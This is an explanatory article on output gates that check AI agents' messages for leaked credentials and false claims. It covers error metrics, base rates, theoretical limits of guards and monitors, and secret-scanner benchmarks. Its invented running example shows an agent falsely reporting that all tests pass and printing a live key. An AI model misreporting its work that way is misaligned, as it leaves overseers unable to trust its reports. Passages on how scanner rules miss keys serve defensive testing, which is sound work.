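# Output gates that stop AI agents leaking credentials or making false claims, and how they are tested

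## What an output gate is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and send messages. An output gate checks each of the agent's outputs before it reaches a person or another system, then passes, edits, holds or blocks it. Companies use such checks against many kinds of content, including hate speech and personal data. Leaking credentials and making false claims about what they did are especially important faults in agents that have access to other systems and report on their own work.

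In this invented example, an agent's message both leaks a credential and makes a false claim. A developer asks a coding agent to repair the login page of a web shop. The agent replies that it has fixed the bug, that "all tests pass", and that the developer can try a purchase with the shop's payment key, which it prints in full. The key is live, meaning it still works, so anyone who reads the message can use it. The claim about the tests is false, because two of them fail, and the agent never ran any of them.

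A gate can find the key from the message alone, because many keys follow known formats that a scanner can match. It replaces the key with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the message usable. The claim about the tests is harder to check, because a true claim would have the same wording. The gate has to compare the claim with the action log, where the surrounding software records the agent's tool calls and their results. When it finds no test run after the last edit, it can return the message to the agent with an instruction to run the tests, or hold it for a person to review.

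### Where a gate stands and what it can do

The agent may leak the key before it writes its final answer. It could put the key in a web request, pass it to a second agent, or write it to a memory store from which a later session will repeat it. It could also save the key in a commit, a recorded change to a code repository, where the history keeps it even after someone deletes it from the current files. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, therefore tells builders to send user replies, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs through the same filter. The audit log is easy to forget, but a gate that copies each intercepted key into its own log leaks the key there.

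Commercial toolkits cover these exits unevenly. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output, and a tool guardrail runs only on the tools to which a developer attached it. Both can therefore miss a key that one agent passes to another. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points where content can be inspected: user input, tool calls, tool responses, and the final output. If the developer sets no control for tool calls, the content an agent sends to a tool is not scanned. Microsoft's groundedness check, which tests whether source material supports an answer, is available for models but not yet for agents.

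Masking suits a key but works less well for a false claim, because a reader who finds no mention of tests in a completion message may assume that the agent ran them. AWS recommends masking most sensitive data but blocking credentials and private keys, for which it considers masking insufficient. Holding is slower. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run stops before a sensitive tool call and returns the pending action with a saved state, and the same run resumes after a person approves or rejects the action. For models, Microsoft also offers the lighter option of annotating the text and letting it through.

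A gate can itself fail if the model that checks the claim times out or returns an answer that the software cannot read. The gate then either passes the message, which is called failing open, or withholds it, which is called failing closed. OpenAI recommends failing closed in cybersecurity work if a review times out or becomes unavailable. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies the same policy to claims. Its checker is a language model that receives only one claim and the exact material the claim cites, and must answer in a fixed format whether the material fully supports the claim. An unreadable answer counts as a rejection. An unresolved criterion counts as unmet, but a marker for missing evidence separates it from a criterion that the evidence showed to be unmet. Without this marker, an outage in the checker would look like many false claims by the agent.

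### True, believed or supported

One can ask of "all tests pass" whether it is true, whether the agent believes it, and whether the records support it. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, defines the relations between statement, belief and world in logical notation. For every statement S:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true: states(S) ⇒ true(S).
- An honest system states S only if it believes S: states(S) ⇒ believes(S).
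- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true: believes(S) ⇒ true(S).

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is therefore truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because an agent that mistakes an old test result for a new one may honestly report success.

Belief is also very hard to inspect from outside. *Truthful AI* argues that a developer could build a system so opaque that "belief" has no clear meaning in it, and that training that rewards both honesty and convenient falsehoods could teach a system to believe the falsehoods. A network of AI systems may have no identifiable speaker. The paper compares this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know is false.

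The gate cannot check directly whether a claim is true, because it has only messages and records, not the world they describe. Sometimes it can settle a claim about tests by running them itself, but this works by creating a new record, and nobody can rerun a phone call in which a customer supposedly agreed to a refund. The gate can instead check support, meaning whether the available records establish the claim. The action log is useful here because, unlike a plan or report, it is not written by the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) relies on this difference to compare coding agents' plans and reports with their logged actions.

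An agent's claim that the tests pass can be true without support, if the agent never ran them but they would in fact pass. It can also be false despite having support, if the test program skips a broken test and prints a success message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that counts tool outputs as evidence alongside documents, distinguishes a source that an agent cites from one that supports the claim. For example, an agent might cite a successful test run from before the last edit, but that run does not establish that the finished code works. In a banking example from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an output can contain the same account, balance and limit as a record and still be wrong about whether the balance is above or below the limit.

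Some records do not contain enough information for a gate to decide whether a claim is true. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) defines when the evidence is sufficient. Let E(r) be the evidence kept from a run r, and c(r) the truth value of the claim in that run. The evidence is sufficient for the claim when, for any two possible runs, E(r₁) = E(r₂) implies c(r₁) = c(r₂). For example, if a log keeps file edits but not commands, a run with passing tests and a run with no tests can leave identical logs, and no gate reading that log can tell them apart. In Zhu and Chang's study of simulated trades between a buyer and a seller, transcripts with recorded outcomes were sufficient for none of twelve claims, while their fuller record was sufficient for all twelve. They chose both the claims and the fuller record, and their method does not cover intentions or facts outside the system.

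This is why a careful checker needs a third verdict. Zhu and Chang's program returns pass, invalid or inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues sort claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. Their method, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises and builds on, requires the policy, the scope, the relevant records and their writers, and the decision rule to be fixed in advance. They also show that a log written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. Protecting the log against later tampering does not solve this, because the missing entry may never have been written.

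### Counting errors in one table

An output gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty output that it passes, and a false alarm is an acceptable output that it flags. Any useful score has to count both, because a gate that blocks everything has no misses. Similarly, a system that states nothing counts as both truthful and honest under the definitions in *Truthful AI*.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich supply a small real case. They used a language model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then read 99 of the claims themselves. If one treats the model as a gate that flags unsupported claims, the results form this table:

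| | Model flagged the claim | Model passed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader: unsupported | 26 caught | 37 misses |
| Human reader: supported | 7 false alarms | 29 correct passes |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the gate flags, here 26 of 63, or 41%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 26 of 33, or 79%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the gate flags, here 7 of 36, or 19%. Much of the trouble with rare faults comes from confusing this rate with precision, which has a different denominator.

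Two further measures each summarize the table in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 54% here. It does not count the 29 correct passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of acceptable items passed. It is 61% here, against 50% for a coin toss. The researchers sampled claims by the model's verdict rather than at random, so the recall and false-positive rate describe only these 99 claims. They judged the model too generous to the agents and drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

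A two-by-two table has no cell for "undecided", so results can depend heavily on how a tester counts undecided items. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. Their own checker left some entries undecided. Counting those entries as valid gave a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of 5.1%. Excluding them, which left the 86% of entries that received a verdict, gave a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%.

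### Why rare faults make most alarms false

The base rate is how common the fault is among the outputs a gate checks. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages, of which 20 contain a live secret, and its gate has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The gate catches 18 of the 20 secrets and misses 2. It also flags 1% of the 9,980 clean messages, which is about 100 false alarms. Only 18 of roughly 118 alarms are real, so precision is about 15%.

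| | Gate with 1% false-positive rate | Gate with 0.1% false-positive rate | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets caught, of 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 | 0 |
| Precision | 15% | 64% | undefined |
| F1 | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% | 50% |
| Plain accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The first gate scores lower than having no gate on plain accuracy, the share of all messages handled correctly. The two gates have nearly the same balanced accuracy, though one gives its reviewers ten times as many false alarms as the other.

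The ratio of true alarms to false alarms equals (recall / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate)). Perfect recall would raise the first gate's precision only from 15% to about 17%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 64%. On a test set that is half secrets and half clean text, the same gate would have a precision of 99%.

Researchers studied this problem in computer security long before AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) describes a hypothetical site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore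 the alarms. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* says something similar happens with agents, where overly broad filters erode users' trust and lead teams to weaken or disable the filters.

Recent tests with real detectors support the calculation. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 88% of the time. But with 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. That precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the kind of harmless session included. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. For invented references, Kim and colleagues estimated that the most precise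 independent checker would reach about 16% precision if 2% of references were false. That checker caught fewer than half of the false ones.

Low precision can be a deliberate choice when people read every alarm. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, describes a scan of its own tasks for text that might give away the answers. The scanner was set to trigger too often, and human readers found no real leak among its 348 hits. That many false alarms is tolerable in a one-off audit of seven tasks, but operators would soon switch off a gate that blocked 348 acceptable messages.

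### What zero observed errors shows

A report that a gate made no errors means little without the number of chances it had to make one. If trials are independent and each has an error probability p, the chance of no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for samples above 30.

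If the invented company's gate raises no false alarms on 300 clean messages, its false-positive rate could still be 1%, the rate at which 85% of the alarms were false. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 clean messages with no false alarms. They need to count misses separately, using the number of secrets as n instead of the number of messages. If the gate catches all 50 planted secrets, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

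Smaller samples need the exact formula. Zhu and Chang's checker raised no false alarms on eight harmless variations. In a random sample of eight, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31%, but these eight were not a random sample, and Zhu and Chang present the result as a test of conformity to their specification. The medical guide also covers how thorough the search for harm was. For a gate, zero reported misses may only mean that nobody checked the messages it passed for leaked keys.

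### Claims, messages and tasks

If a gate has a false-positive rate of 1% per message and an agent sends 50 acceptable messages during a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, assuming errors are independent. The same calculation applies to references. The most precise independent checker in Kim and colleagues' comparison wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references, so a paper with 40 genuine references would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors cluster, which changes these figures, but a rate per item still cannot be used as the rate per paper or per task.

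The right unit for counting detected secrets depends on what the gate does when it finds one. If a message contains the same key three times and the scanner finds two of the copies, its recall per copy is 67%. If the gate then blocks the whole message, the key is safe and recall per message is 100%. If it masks only the copies the scanner found, the third copy still leaks the key.

Claims raise a similar difficulty. *Replayable Financial Agents* defines support as the number of supported claims in an output divided by the number of checkable claims. A completion message with nine accurate remarks about file names and one false "all tests pass" scores 90%, although the developer was relying on the false claim. An output with no checkable claims has no score, and the paper recommends reporting that there were none instead of recording perfect support.

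## What can be proved about perfect output filters

Testing can put an upper bound on a gate's error rate, but no finite test can show that the rate is zero. A mathematical proof could, because it covers every possible output. An error-free gate provably exists for some rules and is provably impossible for others. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies exactly which rules allow one.

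### Generators, policies and guards

In this model, a generator is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a string. A policy is a set B of forbidden strings, and all other strings are permitted. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always stops with a verdict of block or pass. It may be a banned-word filter or a language model.

- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so it has no misses.
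- A guard is permissive if it passes every permitted output, so it has no false alarms.
- A guard is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. Achieving both is harder, and how hard depends on whether the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether any given string is forbidden.

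Theorem 1 concerns a generator that can produce every finite string:

- An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.
- For an undecidable B, no guard can limit its errors to a finite number of outputs. A sound guard has infinitely many false alarms, and a permissive guard has infinitely many misses.

One direction of the proof assumes that an algorithm decides B. The guard runs this algorithm on each output and blocks any output it classifies as forbidden.

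For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string w is forbidden. The guard also takes a prompt as input, and its verdict is guaranteed to be correct only for outputs that the generator can produce from that prompt. We therefore try all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator returns w. This search always ends because the generator can produce every string. We then give the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and its verdict is correct. This works for any w, so the procedure decides B.

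If B is undecidable, this procedure must give wrong answers for infinitely many strings. If it were wrong for only finitely many, a programmer could list those strings in a table with the right answers and have the procedure check the table first. The patched procedure would then decide B, which is impossible.

The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so it still holds if the guard uses a larger model or more training data. Random choices do not help either. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, every randomized guard that always finishes running is wrong at least half the time on some output.

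### Which secrets and claims a gate can check exactly

Whether a message contains a key from a registered list is decidable, because a simple machine can read the message once, character by character, and give the right answer. The same holds for any key format that a regular expression can describe, such as a fixed prefix followed by forty letters or digits.

The guard is exact only with respect to its list. It passes a key that nobody registered, and if someone registered the password "summer", it correctly blocks a message about summer holidays. A message containing a live key becomes harmless once the key's owner revokes it, so the text alone does not determine whether a key is live. Amer and colleagues warn that perfect compliance with a policy does not establish safety, because someone may need a blocked output. For example, an agent might quote an exposed key to warn that the key has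 leaked.

False claims are harder to filter, even in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list exactly the true statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication, "for every" and "there exists". A guard that could always tell true statements from false ones would produce such a list if run on every statement in turn, so no algorithm can do this. An algorithm can easily check individual sums, however, and in principle it can check every statement that uses addition without multiplication.

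No guard can correctly judge, for every script, a coding agent's claim that "this never deletes a customer record". For any program p, there is a script that first runs p in isolation and then deletes a customer record. That script deletes the record exactly if p finishes, so a guard that could judge the claim for every script could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Amer and colleagues prove the same limit for every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, unless the policy forbids all programs or none.

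A time limit can make such claims decidable. "This script deletes no record in its first million steps" is decidable because the gate can run the script for a million steps in a test environment. In the web shop example, "all tests pass" is decidable for the same reason if the tests have a time limit. There is no such general check for "the login code handles every possible input correctly".

Engineers can prove claims about particular programs, and have done so for an operating-system kernel. A gate could require the agent to attach a proof to each claim, and then check the proof. Checking a proof always finishes, even when searching for one would not. However, the gate would block some true claims, because any program that outputs only true sentences of arithmetic must omit infinitely many other true ones.

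### What the theorem leaves open

A guard that errs on infinitely many possible outputs can still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over outputs, some sound guard (one that never passes a forbidden output) blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. For a target of one in a thousand, the guard can use a finite list of strings that covers more than 99.9% of what the generator produces. It passes the permitted strings on the list and blocks everything else, so fewer than one message in a thousand is a false alarm. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate. But this construction is not a practical recipe, because somebody must classify the list correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every list.

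A gate's average error rate is also a poor measure of how well it stops an attacker who searches for the messages it misjudges. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the gate half the time, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however accurate the gate is on ordinary messages. The same reasoning applies to decidable policies if the gate that enforces them is imperfect.

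Real agents have a maximum output length, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Their possible outputs are finite in number, so a table listing the right verdict for each one would be an exact guard. For messages of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, the table would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. A much smaller exact guard may exist for a given policy, but if the policy is undecidable for outputs of unlimited length, no single algorithm can produce an exact guard for any length limit it is given.

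A gate can also decline to answer, as the checkers with an "inconclusive" verdict do. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how much such a system can cover without ever being wrong. The result concerns a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, from which some statements can be proved, others can be refuted, and some can be neither. Imamura shows that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A checker that always stops and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that its own axioms prove or refute. Searching through all proofs one by one would eventually settle each of these statements, but the search would never end on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation.

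*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends the broader claim that language models must hallucinate, because a model that generalizes to an open world cannot guarantee that it is correct. But the paper objects to some earlier arguments for that claim, because a model can respond that it cannot solve a problem, and because proofs that a model makes infinitely many errors require infinitely many inputs. Imamura's result is compatible with these objections. It limits how often a system can give a guaranteed answer, but does not estimate how often real models are wrong.

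### Judging text and watching actions

No guard can always determine from a script's text whether it will delete a record, but software that monitors the script as it runs can stop the deletion. This software, which Amer and colleagues call a monitor, checks each action just before it happens and either allows it or stops the program. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. This is easy for a fixed list of forbidden actions, because the monitor only compares the next action with the list. However, it must check every action and be able to stop it.

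A monitor can also take earlier actions into account. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it refuses every send. A company could apply this rule to the file that holds its payment key. The monitor would not have to recognize the key in any message, but it would also block harmless messages once the file had been read.

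Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite point and cannot repair later. "The agent's messages reveal nothing about the key" is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have sent if the key had been different, and the monitor sees only the actual run. A monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending.

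Schneider's model assumes that the monitor can stop whatever it sees. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can refuse the login even though it could not prevent the failure. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, software that reads an agent's log after an email is sent can detect a leaked key but cannot prevent the leak.

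Watching actions helps less with false reports, because delivering the text is itself the harmful action. The monitor has to assess the text before delivery, and Amer and colleagues prove that this is no easier than the guard's task. The monitor can still limit the effects of a false "all tests pass" by blocking the release of new code unless the log contains a passing test run since the last edit, which makes the false report matter much less.

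### Limits on time, and recipients who can decode

A decidable policy may still take far too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters with realistic limits on computing time. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, preset amount of computation to solve. For any language model, they construct a second model with a similar running time and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

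Ball and colleagues prove that no efficient filter outside a model works for every model and every standard of harm. They conclude that such filters cannot make a model safe, which is a broader claim than their theorem supports. They constructed both the model and the standard for the proof, and they acknowledge that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognize, as it is with a registered key. They defend such artificial cases by citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a weakness that had once looked contrived.

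Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that whether a string should be forbidden depends on who reads it. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version should also be forbidden for any recipient who can decode it. Suppose the model can apply any reversible encoding, and the gate does not know which ones the recipient can undo. Any harmless-looking message could then be an encoding of a forbidden one, so the only consistent policies are to block every message or to forbid nothing.

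This holds even for messages of limited length, where Theorem 1 does not rule out an exact guard. The results do not conflict, because Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden strings in advance, while Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the recipient knows. Matching output against registered keys is therefore exact for the keys as written, but a recipient may still be able to recover a key from output that passes. The assumption that recipients can decode everything is extreme, and it matters much less for an agent that prints a key by mistake. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls, which can prevent leaks in any form by keeping the key from the agent.

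### Learning to detect false statements

Most checkers of factual claims learn from examples instead of applying a fixed rule. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when this can work at all. In their setup, a detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but no indication of which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would output a given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the language model ever outputs a falsehood.

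A detector given only true examples usually fails. Suppose a model can output any whole number, and the correct outputs are either all whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If the limit is 1, the model makes errors, so the detector must eventually report them. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector reports errors again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the examples are consistent with all whole numbers being correct and the model making no errors. In that case, the detector has wrongly reported errors infinitely many times.

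Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for such identification. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state it in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, each candidate set needs a finite group of members that no smaller candidate set also contains. The set of all whole numbers fails this condition if the candidates also include every set of whole numbers up to some limit, because any finite group of numbers fits inside one of those smaller sets. The multiples of an unknown number meet the condition, because the number can eventually be identified from its smallest multiple. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly list that collection as impossible.

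The obstacle disappears if the detector eventually sees every statement correctly labelled "true" or "false", because it can then check whether the model would output any statement labelled "false". If the limit is 5, the detector will at some point see the number 6 labelled "false" and find that the model can output it. This works for every countable list of possible worlds.

The result supports training detectors on labelled mistakes as well as correct text, but it guarantees little about any particular detector. Until the detector receives a label that exposes an error, it wrongly reports that the model makes none, and there is no limit on how long this can take. It also assesses the model as a whole, whereas a gate has to check each message. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong.

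Work on a related problem suggests that even one wrong example can matter. Suppose exactly one statement is false. A learner shown only true statements can identify the false one because it never appears. But if even one example may be wrong, the false statement can appear too, and Li and colleagues show that no learner can then succeed. The learner does better with pairs of statements known to disagree, even if it isn't told which of the two is false. Every correct pair contains the false statement, so the learner can still identify it despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

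### From truth to records

These results suggest that a gate should check whether a message matches a finite record, which can be decidable, rather than whether it is true. This is an inference from the theorems, and none of the papers proves it for agents' reports. In the web shop example, the gate would treat the message and the action log as one string. If the agent reports that all tests pass, the gate would search the log for a complete test run after the last edit, with no failures. A program can do this by reading the log once, so an exact guard for this rule exists.

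Besides a finite log, the gate needs a question that a finite check can answer. For example, a log may contain the full text of a script, but the gate may be unable to tell whether the script would ever delete a record. The log can also be incomplete or wrong, although some gates reduce this risk by querying the affected service before they release a claim. The gate also has to recognize that "everything is green now" is a claim about tests. If it uses a language model for this, the theorem guarantees only the comparison with the log, and testers still have to measure how often the model misreads the message.

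## Secret scanners tested on labelled text

An exact gate for secrets needs a complete list of a company's keys or their formats, which the company may not have. Secret scanners also look for keys nobody has listed. Developers built most of them to search source code, so most tests use code in which people have labelled each suspicious string as either a real secret or harmless.

### Seven ways to find a key

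Suppose the payment company in the web shop example issues keys that start with `pay_live_` and continue with exactly 16 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. The shop's key is `pay_live_7Qm2xR9dKw4ZtB8s`.

A scanner can look for this provider's keys with the regular expression `pay_live_[A-Za-z0-9_-]{16}`, which matches the prefix and then 16 characters from the set in square brackets. It misses an employee's password, a key from a provider that has no rule, and a key split by a line break. It also flags the dummy key `pay_live_1111111111111111`. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) reports the same fault in a real rule for keys of the payment company Stripe.

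Shannon entropy can pick out random-looking strings that have no known prefix. If character i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The 16 characters after the shop's prefix are all different, so each has p = 1/16 and H = 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. In "passwordpassword", the letter s makes up 4 of the 16 characters and six other letters appear twice each, so H = (4/16) × 2 + 6 × (2/16) × 3 = 2.75 bits. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 bits flags the key but not the password. It also flags "ThisIsAReallyLongString", an example from Basak and colleagues, which has about 4.1 bits per character. Their random-looking 47-character string has almost the same entropy, so no useful threshold separates the two.

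Betterleaks, a 2026 scanner from the creator of the popular open-source scanner Gitleaks, looks for secrets using a measure called token efficiency instead of entropy. The scanner uses the kind of tokenizer that splits text for language models, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. The tokenizer splits ordinary language into a few long pieces and a random key into many short ones. The developer reports on the site of the security company Aikido that this measure finds 98.6% of the secrets in CredData, a collection of labelled code, against 70.4% for entropy. These recall figures don't show precision, the share of flagged strings that are real secrets.

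Scanners can also use nearby words as clues. In `api_key = "pay_live_…"`, the variable name suggests that the string is a key. A scanner that relies on such words misses a key that an agent prints on a line of its own, and flags harmless text near the right word. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, reported "add-a-file-using-the-" as a token for the code-hosting service GitLab. The string came from a web address in GitLab's documentation, had a suitable length, and was within 40 characters of the word "gitlab".

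To reduce false alarms, scanners use allowlists of strings, folders or file types to ignore. An allowlist can stop alerts on placeholders such as `YOUR_API_KEY`, but if it covers a test folder, the scanner misses any live key pasted there. The scanner ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets in the benchmark that Basak and colleagues used.

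If the shop registers its key, the gate can search for that exact string. Alternatively, it can store only a hash of the key, a value that is easy to compute from the key but impractical to reverse if the key is long and random. The gate then hashes every 25-character stretch of a message and compares each result with the stored hash. This produces almost no false alarms for random keys, but a single space or line break added inside the key changes the hash, so the gate misses the leak.

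Live verification means checking with the issuer whether a key works. For an Amazon key, TruffleHog sends a harmless request to look up the key's owner. When Basak and colleagues turned verification on, TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% to 90%, and its alerts fell from almost 100,000 to 611. The remaining false alarms included dummy web addresses that contained a password. Verification misses a live key if the issuer's server is unreachable, and each kind of credential needs a separate check. These results don't show how many live keys the scanner missed, because the benchmark labels record whether a string was a real secret, not whether it still worked.

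Finally, a language model can label the strings that regular expressions find as secret or harmless. It typically receives each string with about 200 characters of surrounding text, where a phrase such as "replace this with your own key" can show that the string is a placeholder. The model cannot catch keys that the regular expressions missed, and it also makes mistakes. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), open models given whole code files flagged `calendar.MONDAY`, a standard constant for a day of the week, as a secret.

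### The 2023 comparison and newer results

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a benchmark of 818 public code repositories. Its creators had labelled 97,479 candidate strings, of which 15,084 were real secrets. The results for six of the scanners were:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (name withheld) | 25% | 48% |
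| ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog, without verification | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% |

Recall here is the share of secrets that the scanner reported anywhere in the repository. When the scanner had to report every copy in its exact place, recall fell to 31% for TruffleHog and 3% for GitHub's scanner, but only to 86% for Gitleaks. The stricter figure is the relevant one for a gate that masks keys.

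The benchmark favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which its creators used to collect the candidate strings. Basak and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also counted every alert outside the labelled secrets as false, so a scanner lost precision if it found a real secret that the creators had overlooked.

The scanners also found different secrets. TruffleHog found 98% of database and server addresses but 17% of passwords, while Gitleaks found 41% of the addresses and 85% of the passwords. Gitleaks found 18% of the distinct secrets that ggshield found. A company therefore has to know which kinds of secret its agents can access before it chooses a scanner.

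*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tools on GitHub issue reports, in which developers describe bugs and often paste logs. TruffleHog had 55% precision and 94% recall, and Gitleaks had 49% and 90%. TruffleHog scored higher than in earlier tests, but this does not show that it improved, because the text and the candidate strings were also different.

The ranking of scanners by false alarms even differs between studies. In the 2023 comparison, TruffleHog raised more than three times as many false alarms as Gitleaks. In the *Argus* (2025) test on ten popular repositories, Gitleaks raised 635 false alarms and TruffleHog raised 370. A third scanner, Whispers, raised only 131, mainly because it covers few programming languages and file types.

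### Changing the text around a key

Developers often test a scanner's rule on one or two example keys, usually in quotation marks. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, varied the text around the key instead. The main scanner in the study belongs to GitHub Autopilot, an open-source tool that Mishra built. The scanner has 43 rules and an entropy check for strings that no rule matches. Mishra tested the 24 rules that need neither a nearby keyword nor a fixed structure, such as the header of a private key.

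The test had three steps:

1. A program generated 120 keys for each test condition from the rule's own regular expression, so that every key fitted the rule.
2. It placed the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, including a quoted assignment, a JSON file, a function call and a web address. Where the rule allowed it, the program also generated keys that ended in an underscore or a hyphen.
3. It recorded whether the key's own rule fired, another named rule fired, only the fallback fired, or nothing did.

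Recording which rule fired was essential. In an early version of the test, the program assigned each key to a variable named `SECRET`, and the scanner appeared to find every key because its general keyword rules were reacting to the variable name. Mishra changed the name to `cfg_value`, which exposed the failures.

The right rule fired for at least 99.76% of keys in each of the ten surroundings and for every key that ended in an underscore, but for only 52.33% of keys that ended in a hyphen. The fallback caught another 23.2% of the keys ending in a hyphen, and the scanner reported nothing for 24.5%. The hyphen results cover only the five of the 24 rules that allow a final hyphen.

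The failures come from `\b`, a symbol that many rules use to mark the end of a key. For the shop's key, such a rule would be `\bpay_live_[A-Za-z0-9_-]{16}\b`. The symbol matches only where a letter, digit or underscore is next to another kind of character or the edge of the text. In `"pay_live_7Qm2xR9dKw4ZtB8s"`, the final s is next to a quotation mark, so the rule finds the key. If the key ended in a hyphen, the rule would miss it, because neither a hyphen nor a quotation mark is a letter, digit or underscore.

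Two of the five rules require an exact length, and they found none of the keys that ended in a hyphen. The other three set only a minimum length, so they could match a key without its final hyphen, and did so for 84% to 89% of these keys. A partial match still raises an alarm, but the scanner reports an incomplete key. If the gate sent that incomplete key to the issuer or compared its hash with a registered one, the check would wrongly suggest that the key was harmless.

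The fallback looks for quoted strings of at least 20 characters without dots, so it missed keys for the email service SendGrid, which contain dots. It caught Google Cloud keys but reported them as medium severity instead of high.

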